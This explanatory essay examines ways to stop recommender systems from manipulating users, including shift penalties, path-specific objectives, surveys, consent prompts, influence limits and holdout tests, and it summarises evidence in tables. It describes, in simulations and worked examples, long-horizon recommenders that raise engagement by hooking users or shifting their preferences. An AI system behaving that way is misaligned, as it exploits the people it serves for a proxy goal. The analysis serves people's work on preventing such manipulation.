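A court or regulator can order a platform to change its feed, but someone still has to know which change would help. Researchers have proposed training methods that avoid rewarding a recommender for changing its users, but have tested them only in simulations. Platforms have tried surveys, quality scores and user controls on millions of people, but have mostly measured whether those people kept using the app. There is still no good evidence that any one measure prevents manipulation on a real platform, though several reduce things that probably contribute to it.

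### Penalising changes in what users want

One approach is to penalize a recommender for changing people's preferences. But a company has no record of what its users want, only of what it showed them and what they chose. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) therefore begin by training a model of the users.

A company can forecast how a new recommender would change users' preferences before launching it. It first trains a neural network to estimate a user's current preferences from her history. The model then predicts her next choice, based on the assumption that she is more likely to choose items that better fit her preferences. Training adjusts the network until these predictions match the recorded choices. To test the new recommender, the company has it pick a list of items, and the model simulates the user's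 choice and updates its estimate of her preferences. This repeats for as many steps as the company likes, and the average of many such runs is the forecast.

The forecast doesn't show which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues don't try to define good ones. They choose two "safe" baselines and penalise departures from them. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed if the feed had shown her random items, which they call "natural" and use as a rough substitute for having no recommender. The recommender then maximises

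score = Σ (value now + ν₁ × value by initial preferences + ν₂ × value by natural preferences)

All three terms score the items she chose from this recommender's lists. If she enjoys them only because the recommender has changed her, the first term will be high and the other two low. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and both were 1 in the experiments.

The researchers tested this on simulated users whose tastes are directions on a circle. The users start at around 130° and gradually adopt tastes that they expect the feed to serve better. In two other parts of the circle, people choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. These are the results over ten steps, with small rounding differences in the totals:

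| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender made users' tastes converge. It got the most engagement, but from items that the same users would initially have valued at slightly below zero. The penalty kept users much closer to both baselines.

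The penalty also cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this "slightly lower engagement", but few companies would agree, given that Meta announced a 5.2% gain as a success. For a company that would otherwise use the myopic recommender, the loss is only about 8%. The penalised recommenders were trained to maximise the total in the last column, so that comparison favours them. Their results there show that the training worked, but whether users are better off depends on whether the baselines are good.

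Those tests used the true rules for how users change, which no company knows. When the researchers trained recommenders on the learned model instead, the penalised one still did far better, with a true total of 15.52 against 3.36 for the unpenalised one. The model's estimate for the penalised recommender was nearly right, but it estimated the unpenalised one's total at 7.17, more than twice the true value, presumably because a manipulative recommender takes users furthest from anything in the records. A company using such a model could therefore underestimate manipulation. Carroll and colleagues also acknowledge that they set up the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded.

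### The baseline as a value judgement

The penalty needed to stop a system from hooking a user depends on how far ahead the system optimizes. In Ruth's case, item B hooks her on a video feud. Over three days, always showing her B yields 34 minutes and always showing her A yields 30, so a one-off penalty of more than 4 minutes for hooking her makes A the best choice again. Over 30 days, the penalty would have to exceed 112 minutes. A penalty that restrains a system optimizing over three days may therefore have no effect on one optimizing over a month.

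Carroll and colleagues' penalty avoids this problem because it applies every day. Suppose each day's score is the number of minutes Ruth watches plus the number she would have watched with her initial tastes. Item A then scores 10 + 10 = 20 each day. Item B scores 6 + 6 = 12 on the first day and 14 + 6 = 20 on each later day. Hooking her with item B therefore puts the system 8 points behind on the first day, and it never catches up.

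If the baseline is instead a random feed, Ruth would see item B on about half of all days. One showing is enough to hook her, so there is a 75% chance that she is hooked by the third day. The "natural" Ruth would watch B for an expected 6, 10 and 12 minutes on the three days. Showing B then scores 34 + 28 = 62 and showing A scores 30 + 30 = 60, so the system hooks her, and under the penalty this counts as roughly what would have happened anyway.

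The initial baseline protects Ruth from the feud, but it would also keep her from a lecture course that starts out dull and becomes absorbing. In their paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about a news recommender, which is supposed to change what people believe. The random baseline allows more change, but assumes that a random selection from the catalogue is harmless. Engineers who choose between the two have to judge which influences on a person count as interference, because they can't determine this from the data.

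With either baseline, the penalty doesn't stop a recommender from exploiting weaknesses that people already have. If a feed becomes harder to stop scrolling, users stay longer but their preferences don't change, so there is no shift to penalise. If Nora already liked sad videos when she was lonely, the penalty wouldn't protect her.

### Training a system to ignore the gain

Carroll and colleagues distinguish removing the incentive to change users from hiding it. A heavy penalty removes the incentive because the system no longer gains by changing users. Engineers hide the incentive when they leave that gain in place but train the system as though it didn't exist. Myopic training is the simplest way to do this.

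Making a recommender myopic helps somewhat. In the simulation above, the myopic recommender shifted users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but less. The protection fails when something outside the model's own training selects for later gains, as copying did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Myopia also prevents good uses of foresight, such as introducing someone to a subject in a sensible order.

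In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a more selective method, which lets a system plan ahead but ignores any gain that comes through certain parts of the world. They call these parts "delicate state". Delicate state is subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify what it should be like, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. For example, designers can stop rewarding a feed for changing a person's political beliefs without having to specify which beliefs are correct.

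One example of the path-specific method is a robot fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing in the short path, and the robot could push him into a river. An ordinary system pushes him, while a path-specific one calculates what each action would earn if he stayed where he was. Pushing him then gains nothing, so the robot takes the long path. If he falls into the river for some other reason, though, it takes the short path.

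For Ruth, the delicate state is her taste for the feud. The system calculates how many minutes each plan would yield if her tastes developed as they would if she were shown documentaries. Three days of B would then yield 18 minutes and three days of A would yield 30, so it shows her A. However, the system has no incentive to keep her tastes fixed, and if a friend gets her hooked on the feud, it will show her B. The same happens if the system hooks her by accident, which would take only one random trial of B, even though it has no incentive to hook her.

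Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their method is safe only if the delicate state is also "stable", meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people hear many sides and can think for themselves. The experiment in which seven weeks of X's feed changed people's opinions is some evidence against this.

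The test used Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, where users always become more interested in whatever they see. The method treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service, since a company may fairly earn loyalty by serving people well. It slowed the drift in interests with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. But interests still drifted, and they drifted somewhat even when recommendations were random. Krueger and colleagues' earlier remedy keeps moving recommenders between groups of users so that no recommender benefits from the changes it causes. It looked better at first because it slowed learning, but later it made the recommenders more accurate, and interests drifted more.

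The calculation is also difficult on a real platform because it requires knowing what Ruth would have watched if her tastes had developed differently. Farquhar and colleagues note that beyond a single step, no experiment can reveal this without extra assumptions, so a company would need a model of its users here too.

The method also applies only to training. If the company then uses a 30-day A/B test to choose between versions, the results include every minute gained by getting people hooked. The company could exclude that gain too by counting only each user's first day with a new version, and item B would then lose by 6 minutes to 10. But misleading headlines do best on the first day, before people learn to distrust them, so very short tests would favour clickbait.

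### Changing what the system measures

A company can give the system a better measure of what people want without changing its training method. Most large platforms already do this to some extent. Of the seven platforms at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe, five surveyed users about individual posts or videos. Platforms use models to predict how everyone else would answer, but these predictions can be weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, which means the predictions account for only about 4% of the variation in answers.

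Meta's survey model for Facebook Reels is the best-documented recent deployment. This small model is trained to predict how users would rate a video's match to their interests on a scale from 1 to 5. It uses the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, and other features of the user and the video. The system then modestly boosts videos predicted to match well and demotes the others. The model identifies 66% of the videos that people say match their interests, compared with 45% under the older rules, and 63% of the videos it picks do match, up from 48%. In Meta's large A/B test, low ratings fell by 6.8%, and both retention and engagement rose.

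These figures come from the company, but they are plausible because correcting a misreading tends to raise engagement too. The survey would help Nora less. If she is asked at two in the morning how well a sad video matches her interests, she may truthfully answer 5. Ruth, once hooked, would say the same about the feud. The question measures users' current tastes, including any that the feed has produced, but not whether they are glad to be watching.

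Other survey questions come closer to measuring what users want. In 2020 Facebook ranked political posts partly by predicting whether users would say a post was "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test. But answers depend on the wording. Participants in the workshop had found that people respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make others angry. Companies can also search for a question that gives the answer they want. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Demoting misinformation may be right, but answers to a question chosen for that purpose are weak evidence of what users want.

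A company can also rank by quality scores. It hires people to rate posts, or trains a model to recognise clickbait, and lowers the ranking of whatever scores badly. The evidence on how these scores affect engagement is unusually good because some of it covers years. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed ranked with fewer quality scores. After a month, those users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos had lowered viewing time by 0.5% after three weeks, but eventually raised it.

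A company that tests for two weeks would conclude that quality terms reduce engagement, and might remove them. Over a longer period, the company's interests can match its users', at least for content that people come to regret. This isn't true of content that keeps people coming back. Item B's lead grows for as long as the test runs, and a well-made episode of the feud might score very well on quality.

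A related signal is approval from people who usually disagree. A Facebook study of comments in 2020 found that comments with responses from a politically mixed audience tended to be better than those that appealed to one side. Ranking by this kind of approval makes it harder for a post to succeed by provoking one side, so it should weaken the incentive that led political parties to post more attacks. There is no obvious way it would help a lonely person who is shown sad videos.

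### Asking people how they want to change

Ashton and Franklin think that penalties and path-specific objectives are both flawed because neither involves asking users about their meta-preferences. A platform can't tell from a viewing record whether something is an ordinary pleasure or a guilty one, but it can find out by asking the user.

They suggest that a recommender could warn people how an item may change them and ask for consent, much as film classifications warn viewers about violence. It could also show a user what it has inferred about her. If it has inferred from a few evenings' viewing that she loves 1970s musicals, she could say that this was a passing mood, and the system would treat those evenings as an anomaly. Nora's app might show her at noon that half of last night's videos were sad, up from a tenth in the spring, and ask whether she wants that to continue.

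Warning users and asking for their consent is the most direct answer to the problem, because it works against exploitation as well as preference shifts. But a warning requires a good forecast of what an item will do to a particular person, and the company may not have one. People may also click through consent requests without reading them. Most seriously, Ashton and Franklin admit that a system rewarded for getting consent might first learn to change people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. They believe these are steadier than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a recommender could shift them.

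Their paper reports no experiment. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which most participants chose to limit their own time on apps. People do sometimes act on a wish to want less scrolling if they can do so before the temptation arrives. It is not yet known whether they would make similar choices about content.

A proposal from 2026 would limit how far a system may change someone, whatever she says at the time. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, let θₜ stand for a person's preferences at time t and compare its expected value under the system with its expected value under a baseline:

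Δₜ = d(E[θₜ] with the system, E[θₜ] with the baseline)

where d is some measure of distance. A system is acceptable only if Δₜ never exceeds a limit δ, and if the sum of Δₜ over the whole period stays within a budget B. The baseline can vary with the purpose. For an educational system it might be a human tutor, who is supposed to change the student.

Suppose we measure Ruth's preferences by how long she would watch item B. Hooking her raises this from 6 minutes to 14, so any δ below 8 rules it out. Under a budget, a lasting change counts again every day, so even a half-minute change uses up a budget of 16 in 32 days. Over a long enough period, a fixed budget rules out every lasting change, including those that people are grateful for.

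The formula also has two gaps. Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast a person's preferences change, but as written it limits how far they may be from the baseline at any moment, regardless of how quickly they got there. The formula also compares expected preferences, so opposite changes cancel out. A feed that was equally likely to push someone far to the left or equally far to the right would comply, because her expected position would stay the same.

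Kanwal and Tran add other conditions. One is that a person should endorse what happened when she looks back at the end of the period. On its own, this would allow the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since he approves by then. Another is that the factual errors behind her preferences shouldn't grow, which would probably rule out what happened to Bob. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance, the baseline and the limits for others to choose, and test none of their proposal. They also concede that how a person would be without intervention is a poor baseline for someone who is already addicted. A limit based on it could keep a feed from getting Ruth addicted, but could also keep the feed from helping her quit once she was.

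### Looking for harm before and after launch

Whatever method a company uses, it has to check the results on people. One way is to keep a randomly chosen "holdout" group of users on the old version for months or years. Facebook learned this way that its quality terms worked. But a company can compare the groups only on what it measures, and if it measures only engagement, it won't detect a feed that hooks people like Ruth.

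Broad survey questions about well-being are not much help in detecting the effects of a ranking change. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes typically move measures such as life satisfaction or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, a company needs about 6,300 answers from users with the change and as many from users without it. A large platform can easily collect that many, but many effects are smaller. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a change meant to promote meaningful interactions, which Zuckerberg had said was for users' well-being. The survey found no difference in well-being between people who had the change and a group that had gone without it for six months.

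Narrow questions work better. One platform at the workshop said it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but found it hard to improve teenagers' general well-being. In 2020, Instagram found from users' reports that recent changes had made bullying less severe but no less common. For Nora's app, the useful questions are how people slept and whether they had meant to stop earlier.

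Averages can also hide harm to a minority. Some platforms often find that groups of users respond very differently to a ranking change, while others rarely do. Cunningham and colleagues mention a proposed change to YouTube's recommender to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see most of it. A target like that would give a company a reason to notice Nora even if most of its users were fine.

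Checking a feature's effects before a full launch matters because withdrawing the feature may not undo them. On X, switching on the algorithmic feed changed users' opinions, and the change didn't reverse when the feed was switched off. A company could start with a small group, ask narrow questions, and decide beforehand which answers would stop the launch. It could also use a learned model of its users to decide which versions are too risky to try on anyone, though the simulation suggests such a model may underestimate the risk.

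Outsiders could check a company's work if they had the data, but companies rarely share it voluntarily. European law has begun to require them to. According to Ora de Sibiu's *Comisia Europeană acuză TikTok că feedul For You afectează sănătatea mintală* (2026), the European Commission made preliminary findings in October 2025 about researchers' access to TikTok's public data. Public data can show which videos spread, but to find out whether a feed keeps lonely people awake, researchers would also need to know who saw what and which versions of the feed did best in the company's tests.

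### Controls that few people use

Platforms often answer complaints about their feeds by pointing to the settings. Users can press "not interested", block a topic, or switch to a feed that isn't personalised. These controls allow for differences between people, and they cost a platform little as long as few people use them.

Few people use the controls that platforms offer over ranking. Most platforms at the workshop said that no more than a few percent of their users touched any of them, apart from choosing whom to follow. In 2022, between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had left the algorithmic feed. *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective*, a survey by Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, gives a higher figure of 26%, perhaps because it counts anyone who had ever used any content control. Another 47% knew about the controls but had never used them, and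 22% hadn't heard of them. Among those who had used them, 44% noticed no change and 38%, or roughly one in ten of all users surveyed, said their experience improved.

Low use of a protective setting doesn't prove that people are content without it. When Meta tested hiding the number of likes on posts, 0.72% of users hid them when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% kept them hidden when the setting was on by default. This nearly fiftyfold difference suggests that the off switches in the proposed Digital Fairness Act would protect few people who don't look for them. A protective default still leaves people free to reject it, and many evidently will, since 65% in the same test turned the like counts back on.

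The design of a control also affects how many people use it. One platform increased the use of a control as much as tenfold by making it easier to find or by prompting people. Other platforms seem to have made controls harder to find. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender that doesn't rely on profiling. In April 2025 Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights group, helped bring a complaint to the Irish regulator about how Meta provides this option on Facebook and Instagram. In a complaint against YouTube, EDRi (2026), the European Digital Rights group, calls the option there counter-intuitive and hard to reach, and says users who switch off profiling get no real alternative feed. These are the complainants' claims, which regulators will have to judge.

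Platforms have a motive to make an unprofiled feed unattractive. In the 2020 election experiments, people with a chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram. But an unprofiled feed may not be what users need. DSA Observatory's *The Regulation of Recommender Systems Under the DSA* (2024) notes that its usefulness is debated, and describes the finer controls on Meta's platforms and TikTok as limited to options such as filtering out particular words or hashtags. A feed of the most popular posts would involve no profiling but would still reward posts that provoke people. Nora needs recommendations based on her taste in comedy but not on her loneliness, and a word filter can't provide them.

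Controls must also affect what the system recommends. The European Commission has complained that TikTok puts viewing time ahead of "not interested" feedback. People can find and use that control, but it may change their recommendations too little.

However, controls can help people who never use them. Facebook's users reacted negatively to posts only about 0.5% as often as they reacted positively, but the company trained a model on such feedback to predict which posts people would dislike. When it used the model in ranking, survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral posts became 8–10% less common. A company has to guard against organised groups who report posts because they disagree with them, and the people who give feedback may not resemble those who most need protection. Still, using the feedback this way seems better than relying on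 each user to adjust their own feed.

### What each measure blocks and costs

The measures differ in whether they address misreading, exploitation of existing weaknesses, or preference shifts.

| Measure | Misreading | Exploiting weaknesses | Shifting preferences | Cost to the platform | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on shifts | No | No | Yes, relative to a baseline | 30% of a long-horizon system's engagement | Simulation |
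| Path-specific objective | No | No | Removes the incentive but not side effects | Little accuracy, under 15% more training time | Simulation |
| Surveys | Yes | Partly, with the right question | No | Can raise engagement | Platform tests |
| Quality scores | No | Partly, as with clickbait | Little | Small loss at first, then a gain | Platform tests lasting up to two years |
| Asking for meta-preferences | Yes | Yes, if the system obeys the answers | Yes, unless it shifts those too | Unknown | None for content |
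| Influence limits | No | No | Yes, relative to a baseline | Unknown | None |
| Holdouts and harm tests | Detect it | Detect it, with the right questions | Detect it, with the right questions | Slower launches, lost gains | Platform tests |
| User controls | Partly | For the few who use them | Little | Small, unless the default changes | Platform tests and surveys |

Companies have mostly adopted the measures that are also good for business. Correcting a feed's misreading of what users want makes them happier and keeps them on the app, so Meta ran a survey without a regulator forcing it to. Demoting clickbait is also profitable in the long run. But when a company profits from a user's weakness or from a change in their tastes, an effective measure will usually lower engagement and so look bad in the company's own tests.

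Routine testing can undo a measure that the company has adopted. Suppose Ruth's app uses the penalty based on her initial tastes, with a weight of 1, and plans 30 days ahead. It shows her documentaries. An engineer then tries a weight of 0.9. Always showing A now scores 300 + 0.9 × 300 = 570, and always showing B scores 412 + 0.9 × 180 = 574, so the new version hooks her. She watches for 412 minutes instead of 300, and the new version easily wins its A/B test. The engineer may think he has only corrected a penalty that was slightly too strict. To prevent this, the company would have to stop teams that it judges by viewing time from changing the weight.
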